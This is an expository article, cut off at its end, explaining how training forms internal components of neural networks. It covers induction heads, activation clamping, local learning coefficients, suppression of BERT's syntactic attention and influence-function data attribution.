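# How Training Builds a Neural Network's Internal Variables: From Observing Components to Proving Their Formation

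## What it takes to say where an internal variable came from

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study trained neural networks, often language models, and try to find out which parts of a network produce a given behaviour and by what steps. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people design a network's learning procedure but do not choose what the network learns.

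A smaller body of research investigates why training produced the components that interpretability researchers find. The goal is to identify which regularity in the training data was responsible for a component, and how thousands of small weight changes turned that regularity into a working component. Inspecting the finished network rarely settles this, because the same component could have arisen from different data or through a different sequence of weight changes.

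### Transformers and how they train

Much of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector called its embedding. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has two components, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream before layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a normalisation step,

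$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. Every component adds its output to the stream, so the final vector equals the embedding plus all of those outputs. This lets researchers trace an effect to a single component.

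An attention module contains several attention heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream at position $t$ by three weight matrices to get a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value vector $v_t$. The attention score for a pair of positions is the product of one position's query with the other's key, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that are positive and sum to one:

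$$s_{tj} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{tj} = \frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{\sum_i e^{s_{ti}}}.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then adds $W_O \sum_j a_{tj} v_j$ to the residual stream at position $t$, where $W_O$ is a fourth weight matrix. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head attends to, and value vectors determine what information it takes from them. In a model that predicts the next token, the sums run only over the current and earlier positions.

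After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at each position into a probability for every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the actual next token, averaged over many positions. Training starts from random weights $\theta_0$. At each gradient step, the optimizer computes how the loss would change with each weight and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L_t(\theta_t)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Common optimizers also rescale the step. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

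The final weights equal the random initial weights plus the sum of all the training steps. In a sense this sum shows where a component came from, but it is a very long list of numbers. An explanation has to identify the relation in the training text that made so many steps change the weights in similar directions.

### One variable, four questions

English verb agreement is an example of a data relation, a regularity in the training data that one can state without mentioning any network. Plural subjects take plural verbs, so "The keys to the cabinet" takes "are", while "The key to the cabinets" takes "is". Suppose that just before the verb, a trained transformer's residual stream encodes whether the subject is plural, and that later layers use this to choose the verb. The encoded quantity is an internal variable. Its geometry is the arrangement of the residual stream vectors $h$. For example,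 the plural and singular cases might form two clusters separated along a single direction $w$, so that $h \cdot w$ gives the value of the variable.

Probing tests whether the network encodes the subject's number. A researcher collects residual stream vectors, labels them singular or plural, and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the label. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the information is present, but it may be that no later layer uses it. The probe may also have found something that usually accompanies the subject's number, such as the number of the nearest noun. A very flexible probe can even compute the subject's number itself instead of reading it from the vectors. Comparing the probe with another trained on random labels helps guard against this. Barez and colleagues recommend treating probing as a source of hypotheses for other methods to test.

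To find out whether the network uses the variable, researchers change it and watch the output. This is an activation intervention. They can delete the component along $w$,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

or overwrite it with the component from a sentence that has a singular subject. If the prediction flips from "are" to "is", the network was using that direction. If nothing happens the result is ambiguous, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere, and a deletion can also damage unrelated information that happens to lie along $w$. Even a clean flip is a fact about the finished network. It leaves open whether the variable came from pairs like "keys are", from sentences with a phrase in between, or from pronouns, since "they" also carries number.

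Counterfactual retraining tests whether a variable's formation depends on particular features of the data. It involves training the network again with a single change, for example with "is" and "are" shuffled at random but the pronouns left alone, and checking whether the variable still forms. The comparison needs several random seeds (different random starting weights and data orders), because a difference between two single runs could be due to chance. Removing data can also change how the network handles the rest. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which deleting some people's personal information from the training set increased memorisation of the personal information that remained. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers often confuse two meanings of calling data "responsible" for a result. It can refer to what would happen in general if the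 data were reshuffled and the network retrained, or to how much each example contributed to this particular run. The answers differ because examples that come later in training have more influence on the result.

Even if the retraining works as hoped, and the number direction never appears without verb agreement, that result would not explain why training built one direction that all nouns share. The network could have fit the same data by storing a separate verb preference for every noun.

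Answering that takes a derivation, and it helps to shrink the example until one can follow every update. Let the verb come straight after the noun, and let the network consist of an embedding $e_n$ for each noun and one readout vector $u$, with $u \cdot e_n$ as the log-odds of "are" over "is". Write $s_n = +1$ for a plural noun and $-1$ for a singular one, and let $p_n$ be the noun's frequency. The average loss is $L = \sum_n p_n \log(1 + e^{-s_n u \cdot e_n})$. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

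$$\dot e_n = p_n s_n\, \sigma(-s_n u \cdot e_n)\, u, \qquad \dot u = \sum_n p_n s_n\, \sigma(-s_n u \cdot e_n)\, e_n,$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Both $p_n$ and $\sigma$ are positive. Every plural noun therefore moves along $u$ and every singular noun moves the opposite way. No noun's update depends directly on any other noun's embedding, yet they all end up spread along one line, because they all feed the same readout.

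The equations also show when the direction appears. While the vectors are small, $\sigma$ is close to one half, and differentiating the second equation gives $\ddot u = \tfrac14 \left(\sum_n p_n^2\right) u$. Apart from a decaying term, $u$ grows exponentially at the rate $\tfrac12 \sqrt{\sum_n p_n^2}$, so little seems to happen at first and then the direction appears quickly. The square root measures how strongly nouns and verbs correlate in the data. This agrees with older theory on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear step between them. Barez and colleagues report that in such networks, separate components of the input-output correlation develop at different rates, and the stronger ones tend to come first.

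The derivation also predicts that no number direction would form if the model were retrained on data in which each noun takes "is" and "are" equally often. The pushes along $u$ and against it would cancel when the log-odds are zero, and would otherwise move the log-odds back towards zero.

This small network has no attention, and in its inputs no other noun, such as "cabinet", comes between "keys" and the verb. In this field, a proof of formation is a theorem about a fully specified network, usually a simplified one, under stated assumptions about the data, the starting weights and the optimizer. Only experiments on a large language model can show whether it acquired its number direction in the same way.

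### How a finished network can mislead

One might hope to skip all this and infer a component's origin from what it appears to do. Two cases suggest caution.

The first concerns image classifiers, in which many single neurons respond strongly to one category of picture and weakly to the rest. Researchers measure this class selectivity with an index

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max} + \epsilon},$$

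where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class, $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all the others, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores close to 1. Such neurons looked like readable parts of the classifier's mechanism.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need class-selective neurons. They added a term to the loss that raised or lowered selectivity during training. When they lowered it in ResNet18, an image network that they trained on the Tiny ImageNet collection, accuracy on test images rose by more than 2%. In ResNet20, which learned from the CIFAR10 collection, they could cut selectivity to 40% of its usual level without hurting accuracy, and removing almost all of it cost about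 2%. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in every model and dataset they tried.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity while training ResNet-50, a larger image network, on the ImageNet collection. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the data). Over the next few epochs it fell partway back in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last block of layers. Penalising selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start of training made the final network clearly less accurate, whereas starting the same penalty at any point from epoch 1 to epoch 5 did almost no harm. The researchers conclude that the selective neurons in those layers of a finished network are left over from a brief early phase in which they were useful.

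A researcher with only the final weights could not have guessed this. But Leavitt and Morcos claimed only that selectivity *can* impair a network, although Biderman and colleagues retell the work as a finding that selective neurons damage performance, followed by an explanation. Ranadive and colleagues also found that the last layers depend on selective neurons throughout training. Nor was the early damage permanent, since a network whose penalty ended after the first few epochs slowly recovered over 20 or more further epochs. So strong a penalty may also harm a barely trained network for reasons that have little to do with selectivity, since a strong push in the opposite direction during the first four epochs hurt as well.

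Ranadive and colleagues offer a guess about why early selectivity would help. Early and late layers have very similar representations at that stage, which suggests that the network is still close to linear and that all its layers are learning crude class detectors together. They leave the mechanism open. On the four questions, they altered training and learned something about what mattered and when, but they have no derivation.

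The second case concerns sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding interpretable features in language models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations through a very wide hidden layer in which only a few units are active at a time. Researchers hope each hidden unit, or latent, will represent one recognisable concept. There are too many latents to inspect by hand, so they have a language model write an explanation of each and then score how well the explanation predicts where the latent is active.

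Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to several Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies of them with random weights. Some copies were the models before training. Others had their trained weights replaced with noise of the same mean and variance. In the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the random versions scored lower. A control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored near chance, which shows that the procedure can produce low scores.

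A random network can pass such a test because its input already has structure. Suppose each activation vector is a mixture of a few features, $x = Dz$ plus noise, where $z$ is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix gives $Wx = (WD)z$ plus noise, which is still a mixture of the same few features. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs look sparser, but did not determine which effect matters more.

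Sparse autoencoder latents from the random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, whereas latents from the trained models responded to more varied tokens in later layers. Sparse autoencoders may therefore capture some of what training adds, but the usual scores do not reflect this difference.

This can seriously mislead a study of formation, because training did not build a structure that was present before the first gradient step. In the agreement example, a random network still carries the identity of "keys" along its residual stream, so a probe trained and tested on the same nouns could classify their number correctly. Testing the probe on nouns left out of its training data would distinguish this network from one that has learned a number variable, since random embeddings have no common number direction.

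### From circuits to development

Attempts to look inside neural networks go back at least to the 1980s, but the current approach took shape in 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues began the "Circuits" research programme. They proposed to describe image networks as features joined by understandable algorithms. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues extended the approach to transformers, and the description of components as reading from and writing to a shared residual stream is largely theirs. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes how methods progressed to harder questions: first whether a property is encoded, then whether a component causes a behaviour, then what algorithm connects input to output. All three questions concern a network that has finished training.

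In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, form within a short stretch of a language model's training. Around the start of 2023, Neel Nanda, who had worked out how a small transformer performs modular addition, called on interpretability researchers to analyse training dynamics. The problems he listed included whether one could predict from the initial weights which heads would work together, and whether most circuits form suddenly, with the jumps averaging out into a smooth loss curve. He was not sure that studying training was necessary for understanding a finished system, and he warned that adding time to an already confusing object makes it harder to study. But he said it might be necessary if networks turned out to be full of useless remnants from early training.

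Others tried reading the gradients directly. One experiment from the first half of 2023 trained a three-layer language model on Wikipedia text and stored how much each training passage changed each weight, which took 882 gigabytes even for such a small model. One neuron's weights shifted sharply whenever a passage contained the word "war". Switching that neuron off changed the prediction in 56% of the sampled cases where the model predicted "war" either with or without the neuron. This link to "war" was not visible in the neuron's activations alone. The method did poorly on neurons in the first layer, and even at its best it connected words to weights without explaining why the weight changes together produced anything useful.

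Later in 2023 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues set out a research agenda called developmental interpretability, the study of how mechanisms form, change and settle during training. Its main tool so far is the local learning coefficient, which measures how much the weights can vary around their current values while the loss stays low. In transformers, estimates of this coefficient change at about the times when known structures form. Barez and colleagues caution that in nearly all such evidence, researchers find the event after training and then match it to a change in the coefficient, and that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition in advance. A change in the coefficient also does not identify the relation in the data behind it. Biderman and colleagues judge that most mechanistic interpretability still describes what a network computes and leaves aside why those computations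 developed. They would measure progress by the ability to predict, redirect and design training.

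## Induction heads: watching a circuit form and holding its parts fixed

The induction head is a useful first case because researchers know how it works in small transformers and have watched it form. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a passage and the current token is "Mrs", this attention head raises the probability of "Dursley". It depends on another head in an earlier layer, and the two make up the induction circuit. Nelson Elhage and colleagues described this circuit in 2021, in two-layer transformers with attention but no MLPs.

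### How two heads continue a sequence

If the pattern in the tokens A B C A B repeats, the next token is C. To predict it, the network has to find the earlier B and copy the token that came after it.

The earlier layer contains a previous-token head, which at every position attends to the position just before. At position 3 it attends to B and adds a transformed copy of B's embedding to the residual stream. Writing $e_B$ and $e_C$ for the embeddings and $M$ for the head's value and output matrices multiplied together, the residual stream at position 3 becomes

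$$h_3 = e_C + M e_B.$$

Position 3 now carries its own token and also the token that preceded it.

In the next layer, the induction head works at position 5, where the current token is B. Its query comes from B's embedding, and its keys come from the part of the residual stream that the previous-token head wrote. Leaving out the scaling factor, the attention score between positions 5 and 3 is roughly

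$$s_{53} \approx (W_Q e_B)\cdot(W_K M e_B).$$

In a trained circuit this product is large when the same token appears on both sides and small otherwise. Position 3 is the only one that follows a B, so it gets most of the attention. The identity of C barely affects the score, but it affects the output because the value vector at position 3 carries C and the head's output matrix turns that vector into a higher probability for C.

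This works for any pair of tokens, even two that never occurred together in training. A standard one-layer transformer cannot do it because its keys contain no information about the preceding token.

Tracing such a path through the weights is much harder in a model with MLPs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that would come next if the repetition continued, and its output must make that token more likely. The tokens are random so that the head can't rely on common phrases.

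The prefix-matching score measures the attention half of the definition. It is the average share of attention that a head gives to the correct earlier position. For a block of $P$ random tokens shown twice, that is

$$\mathrm{PM} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{t=P+1}^{2P} a_{t,\;t-P+1}.$$

In A B C A B the block length is 3, so at position 5 the formula uses the attention weight on position 3. A head that always puts all its attention on the right position scores 1.

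A high score does not show which circuit a head belongs to. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different circuit in GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model. In that circuit, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and fetches its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one.

### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, each trained once, ranging from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They studied in-context learning, where a model predicts later tokens better because it has more preceding text to use. They measured this by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

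In every model with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) to about 0.4, and stayed there. The paper places the change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for large models, although its description of the small models gives 1 to 3 billion. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

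The change in predictions also looked consistent with induction heads forming. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues think induction heads probably caused the improvement, but the two may have appeared together because of a common cause. Training might at that point have produced a general ability to combine heads across layers, which would allow both induction heads and other mechanisms that improve in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for the large models, which makes a coincidence in timing less surprising. They found no scheduled change in the training settings that would explain the timing, though the small models' learning rate was still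 warming up until 1.5 billion tokens, which is inside the window for those models.

So they also changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head could mix the key of the current token with that of the token before:

$$k_j \;\to\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets the number $\alpha$. This gives a head for free what the previous-token head normally provides. One-layer models then went through the sudden change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than the timing alone. A one-layer model has no other layer to combine heads with, so a general ability to combine layers cannot be what improved it. In a large model, where many kinds of combination are possible, that explanation is still open.

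The most direct evidence came from removing (ablating) heads one at a time and measuring the effect on in-context learning. This took more than 50,000 ablations across the small models. In the small models without MLPs, induction heads produced almost all in-context learning from the start of the sudden change to the end of training. In those with MLPs, the effects are harder to interpret because removing a head can disrupt an MLP that relied on the head's usual output. No ablations were run on the full-scale models.

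For large models, Olsson and colleagues offered examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 on random tokens. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, it also attended to the words that would come next in the translation. Another head sorted invented phrases such as "blue pear" and "March snake" by their pattern, putting about 65% of its attention on earlier phrases of the correct type. Such heads may match on meaning as well as exact tokens. These examples don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on such heads, and the researchers rate their evidence for these models as correlational.

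All of this concerns what induction heads do once they exist. The ablations at successive checkpoints show when the heads become useful, but not why they form so suddenly.

### Holding activations fixed while the network trains

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tried to answer that with a task small enough to train on a laptop in about seven minutes. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the correct answer is 0. There were 50 characters and five labels. The pairings of characters and labels changed at random between sequences, so the network had to read them from each sequence instead of memorising them.

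The network was a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. It soon learned to output one of the two labels in its context, which gave 50% accuracy, and then its loss stopped falling. Later the loss dropped suddenly, and accuracy reached 99.99%. The second-layer heads became induction heads during this drop. The network also did well on new characters and on pairs of labels it had not seen together.

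Singh and colleagues found far more induction heads than the task required. Accuracy was still about 98% when they removed the strongest one, Head 3, and also when they removed all the others instead. Removing any other single head had almost no effect, although several could do much of the task alone. Ablating heads one at a time can therefore make a useful head look unimportant, as Olsson and colleagues had also noted. When Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one second-layer head, it still learned the task whichever head they kept, but more slowly. The extra heads therefore seem to speed up learning but not to be necessary for it.

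"What needs to go right for an induction head?" studies formation by clamping chosen activations, which means setting them to ideal values from the first training step onwards while gradient descent trains everything else. The method resembles optogenetics, in which neuroscientists control particular neurons with light. For example, forcing an induction head to put all its attention on the correct label leaves the network only having to learn to copy that label. Clamping the copying step means using the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the network's output scores for those labels.

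Fixing the weights instead would have been simpler but misleading. The second layer learned much more slowly when the first-layer weights came from a trained network with a different random start than when they came from one with the same start. Networks with different starts apparently stored the same information along different directions in the residual stream.

They ran the clamps on a network with Head 3 as its only second-layer head, and compared the loss curves.

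| Clamped to ideal values | Left to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same shape |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
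| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |
| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Close to an exponential fall |

They concluded from this that three subcircuits interact: the previous-token step, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier accounts had focused on the first two and treated copying as easy.

A toy model shows how parts that learn smoothly can produce a sudden change together. Let a network learn three vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ whose product has to match a target:

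$$L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i^* b_j^* c_k^* - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2.$$

The gradient for $a$ contains the factor $b_j c_k$. While $b$ and $c$ are close to zero, improving $a$ barely changes the loss, so $a$ hardly moves, and the same holds for the other two. If $b$ and $c$ are already at their targets, gradient flow gives

$$\dot a_i = \lVert b^*\rVert^2 \lVert c^*\rVert^2\,(a_i^* - a_i),$$

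and $a$ approaches its target exponentially, with no plateau.

The number of parts also affects how quickly they grow. Suppose the parts are single numbers that all equal $x$, and the target for their product is 1. With two parts, $\dot x = x(1-x^2)$, so $x$ grows exponentially while it is small, as the direction for plural subjects did in the verb agreement example. With three parts, $\dot x = x^2(1-x^3)$, so growth is much slower at first. Starting from 0.01, $x$ takes about 5 units of time to get near 1 with two parts and about 100 with three. After the slow start, the product of the three parts rises quickly because each part now strengthens the gradient for the other two.

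This is a good explanation of the plateau and the drop, but Singh and colleagues only matched the shapes of the loss curves and did not derive the transformer's updates from the toy model. None of the clamps in the table leaves the previous-token step as the only thing to learn, so the claim that it is learned smoothly is an inference. The clamps also make the task somewhat easier than in normal training. For instance, when Singh and colleagues supplied the previous-token step, the second layer no longer had to separate a token from the copy of its predecessor in the same vector. Other researchers have since proved, for a simplified transformer, that gradient descent learns an induction head.

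Singh and colleagues trained the network normally, then gave each saved checkpoint a perfect matching step to test how well it could copy. Copying still seemed to appear suddenly. But when they clamped matching to be perfect throughout training, copying improved smoothly. In the normal run, learning to copy was delayed because it depended on the other parts, which a test on checkpoints cannot show.

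The subcircuits also help explain how the data affects when the circuit forms. Adding more characters or more labels delayed the sudden drop. More characters slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they did not test this.

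*Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads* studies when induction heads form, using both natural and synthetic text. A simple equation in the batch size and the context length predicts the timing. Whether the heads form at all depends heavily on how often pairs of tokens repeat and how reliably the second token follows the first. This comes closer to identifying the relation in the data that is responsible for the heads. Others have traced induction heads to individual training samples.

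The relation in the data does not fully determine the circuit. When Singh and colleagues forced a second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label, the network still learned the task by copying both labels and subtracting the wrong one. They had sometimes seen networks learn this solution without being forced to when there were only two labels. They think that with more labels, a half-formed version works too poorly across different labels for training to find it.

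### Measuring a component through the loss around it

Clamping requires a guess about a circuit's parts. The local learning coefficient requires much less, because it depends only on the loss around the current weights. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many weight settings give the same predictions. A point where the weights can vary a lot without affecting the loss is called degenerate.

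Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, applied the idea to single attention heads. They divide the weights into those of one head, $v$, and all the rest, $u$, and keep the rest at their current values $u^*$. Let $\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon)$ be the volume of settings of $v$, near the current $v^*$, at which the loss is within $\epsilon$ of its current value. The refined local learning coefficient is

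$$\lambda = -\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\log_2\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon/2)}{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon)}.$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ measures how fast the acceptable region shrinks as the tolerance $\epsilon$ gets stricter. Suppose a head had a single weight $w$ and the loss rose as $w^2$. The acceptable values would span a length of $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so halving $\epsilon$ would shrink that length by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, and $\lambda$ would be ½. If the loss rose as $w^4$, it would be flatter near the bottom and $\lambda$ would be ¼. A lower coefficient means a more degenerate head. One can also think of $\lambda$ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance halves, so a head with a low coefficient is simple in this sense.

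Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a transformer. Wang and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling slightly different weights for the head and calculating

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(u^*,v)] - \ell_n(u^*,v^*)\right).$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ samples of text, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the sampled weights, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours weights with low loss. An extra term keeps the samples close to the current weights. Researchers can also measure the loss on another kind of text, such as computer code, to see how precisely the head's weights must be set for that text.

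Researchers tracked the 16 heads of a two-layer transformer without MLPs while it trained on the Pile, a large, varied collection of text. The network first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then learned longer common sequences, then formed previous-token heads, and then induction heads. At first the heads had similar coefficients. Later their coefficient curves separated, and grouping the heads by the shape of these curves alone reproduced the types the researchers had assigned from the heads' behaviour. Induction heads and a bracket-matching head ended with low coefficients, while heads that had memorised many particular sequences ended with higher ones.

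Two of the second-layer heads were induction heads, and their final coefficients on the Pile were almost the same. On code from GitHub, though, one had a clearly higher coefficient. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. To test this without relying on the coefficient, they removed each head in turn and looked at which predictions suffered most. For the head with the higher coefficient, these involved more punctuation and special characters.

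Their measurements also revealed a circuit they had not been looking for. Some first-layer heads that had memorised simple sequences began to pass information to second-layer heads, which shifted from simple sequences to harder ones such as nested brackets. The induction and previous-token heads changed function more drastically. At step 8,500 they helped to predict simple sequences, and only later did they take on the roles they had at step 50,000. As with the class-selective neurons in image classifiers, the role of these heads in the final network may not explain why they formed.

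The estimates have serious weaknesses. The method assumes that the current weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely midway through training. The true coefficients of a transformer are unknown, and Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads more than the numbers. Even exact coefficients would describe only the shape of the loss around each checkpoint. Researchers can use them to track how heads form, but not to derive the updates that moved the weights between checkpoints. The head that specialised in code might have acquired its weights from code, as Wang and colleagues suggest, or from other text with similar patterns. Retraining without the code could help show which.

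### After the heads have formed

In-context learning can disappear if training goes on for long enough. Singh and colleagues cite a 2023 study, involving several of them, where this happened in a similar setup. They think it can happen when a task has more than one solution. If every character kept the same label throughout training, for example, a network could read the label from the sequence or store it in its weights, and further training might favour storage. Their 2024 task rules out storage by changing the labels every time, so they can use it to show how induction heads form but not why a network would stop using them. They hope that clamping will help to explain why in-context learning fades.

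Language models may behave differently, since Olsson and colleagues saw no fading by their measure. In their small models without MLPs, induction heads still accounted for almost all in-context learning at the end of training, but those models trained on only about 10 billion tokens and never saw the same text twice. In larger models, the mechanism could have changed even though the score stayed constant at 0.4 nats. Predictions at the 50th token also improve during training, so it probably gets harder to improve on them by the same amount later in the text. Olsson and colleagues are therefore more confident that induction heads explain in-context learning when it first appears than that they still explain most of it at the end of training.

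## Altering training to test what makes attention heads form

Barez and colleagues point out that removing an induction head from a trained model does not show that the ability it supports developed because the head formed. To test that, researchers have to interfere with the head's formation and see how this affects the ability. They can penalise a component in the loss to test what it contributes, or change the training data to test what caused it to form.

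### Suppressing syntactic attention

BERT is an older transformer trained to predict hidden tokens, 15% of those in a passage, from the words on both sides. Some attention heads in a trained BERT specialise in grammatical relations. One head may link verbs to their objects, and another may link adjectives to nouns. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) called this syntactic attention structure and tested whether BERT needs it to handle grammar. They had reason to doubt that it does, because among 25 BERT models with different random seeds, the ones whose attention matched the syntax more closely were no better at grammar.

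They measured the structure by comparing attention with a parse, which links each word to the word it modifies, such as "ugly" to "nests". For each type of relation, they chose the head whose strongest attention most often fell on the right word. The score is the share of words, over all relations, for which the chosen head was right. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

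In normal training the attention score rose abruptly, during a steep fall in the loss that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Grammatical ability started to improve sharply a little later, during the same fall. All three runs followed this order. To test whether the first change caused the second, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma_{ij}, \qquad \gamma_{ij} = \max_h a^{(h)}_{ij} + \max_h a^{(h)}_{ji}.$$

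$L_{\mathrm{MLM}}$ is the usual loss on the hidden tokens. The sum runs over pairs of words that an automatic parser links, $a^{(h)}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $h$, and the maximum is over every head in every layer. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it. Because of the maximum, suppression has to keep every head from attending strongly between linked words, whereas promotion needs only one head to attend strongly.

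| Training | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training prevented the sudden improvement in grammar. Suppressing it for a shorter period shifted when it rose, and the improvement in grammar shifted too, still coming afterwards. This is fairly good evidence that syntactic attention, or something closely tied to it, contributes to grammatical ability.

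The suppressed models still scored well above 50%, although Chen and colleagues call the structure necessary. They accept that these models found other ways to represent some of the grammar. Promoting syntactic attention did not clearly help. The score rose from 75% to 77%, which is within measurement error, and the loss became much worse.

The effect depended heavily on how long the suppression lasted. Suppression for 3,000 steps made the rise in syntactic attention earlier and larger. It also slightly lowered the loss at 100,000 steps, though this advantage had disappeared by 300,000. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the rise, and with long enough suppression there was no sharp rise, even after the penalty ended.

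Chen and colleagues think this happens because syntactic attention competes with another way of predicting words. The loss of the suppressed models also fell suddenly, around step 6,000, apparently because they were learning to use more distant words. Ending the penalty during that fall produced the worst models on every measure, including grammar. Ending it later did less damage.

The penalty may also have affected more than syntax. Grammatically linked words tend to be close together, so penalising attention between them discourages attention to nearby words in general. The suppressed models did attend less to nearby words, which may explain some of their loss in grammar. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty could have acted on a related factor. Penalising attention between equally close words with no grammatical link would help separate the two effects.

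Since the text stayed the same in all these runs, they also leave open which regularity in it produces the syntactic heads.

### Estimating how one sample affects one head

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the training samples most responsible for a particular attention head, then deleted or repeated those samples and trained the model again. Finding them by retraining once for every sample would take far too much compute, so they ranked the samples with influence functions, a statistical method that estimates what would happen if one example counted slightly more in training.

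Suppose the weights $\theta$ minimise the average loss $R$, and a sample $z$ now gets a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. At the new minimum, $\nabla R + \varepsilon \nabla L(z) = 0$. Close to the old minimum, $\nabla R$ is approximately $H\Delta\theta$, where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. Solving for the change gives

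$$\Delta\theta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

Any quantity $f$ that depends on the weights then changes by about $\nabla f^\top \Delta\theta$, so the influence of $z$ on $f$, per unit of extra weight, is

$$I(z,f) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

Training on $z$ pushes the weights along $-\nabla L(z)$. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ allows more movement in directions where the loss is flat and less where it curves sharply, and $\nabla f$ converts that movement into a change in $f$. A positive influence means that giving $z$ more weight in training would raise $f$.

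Influence functions usually measure the effect of a training example on a model's predictions. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* restricts the formula to a single head:

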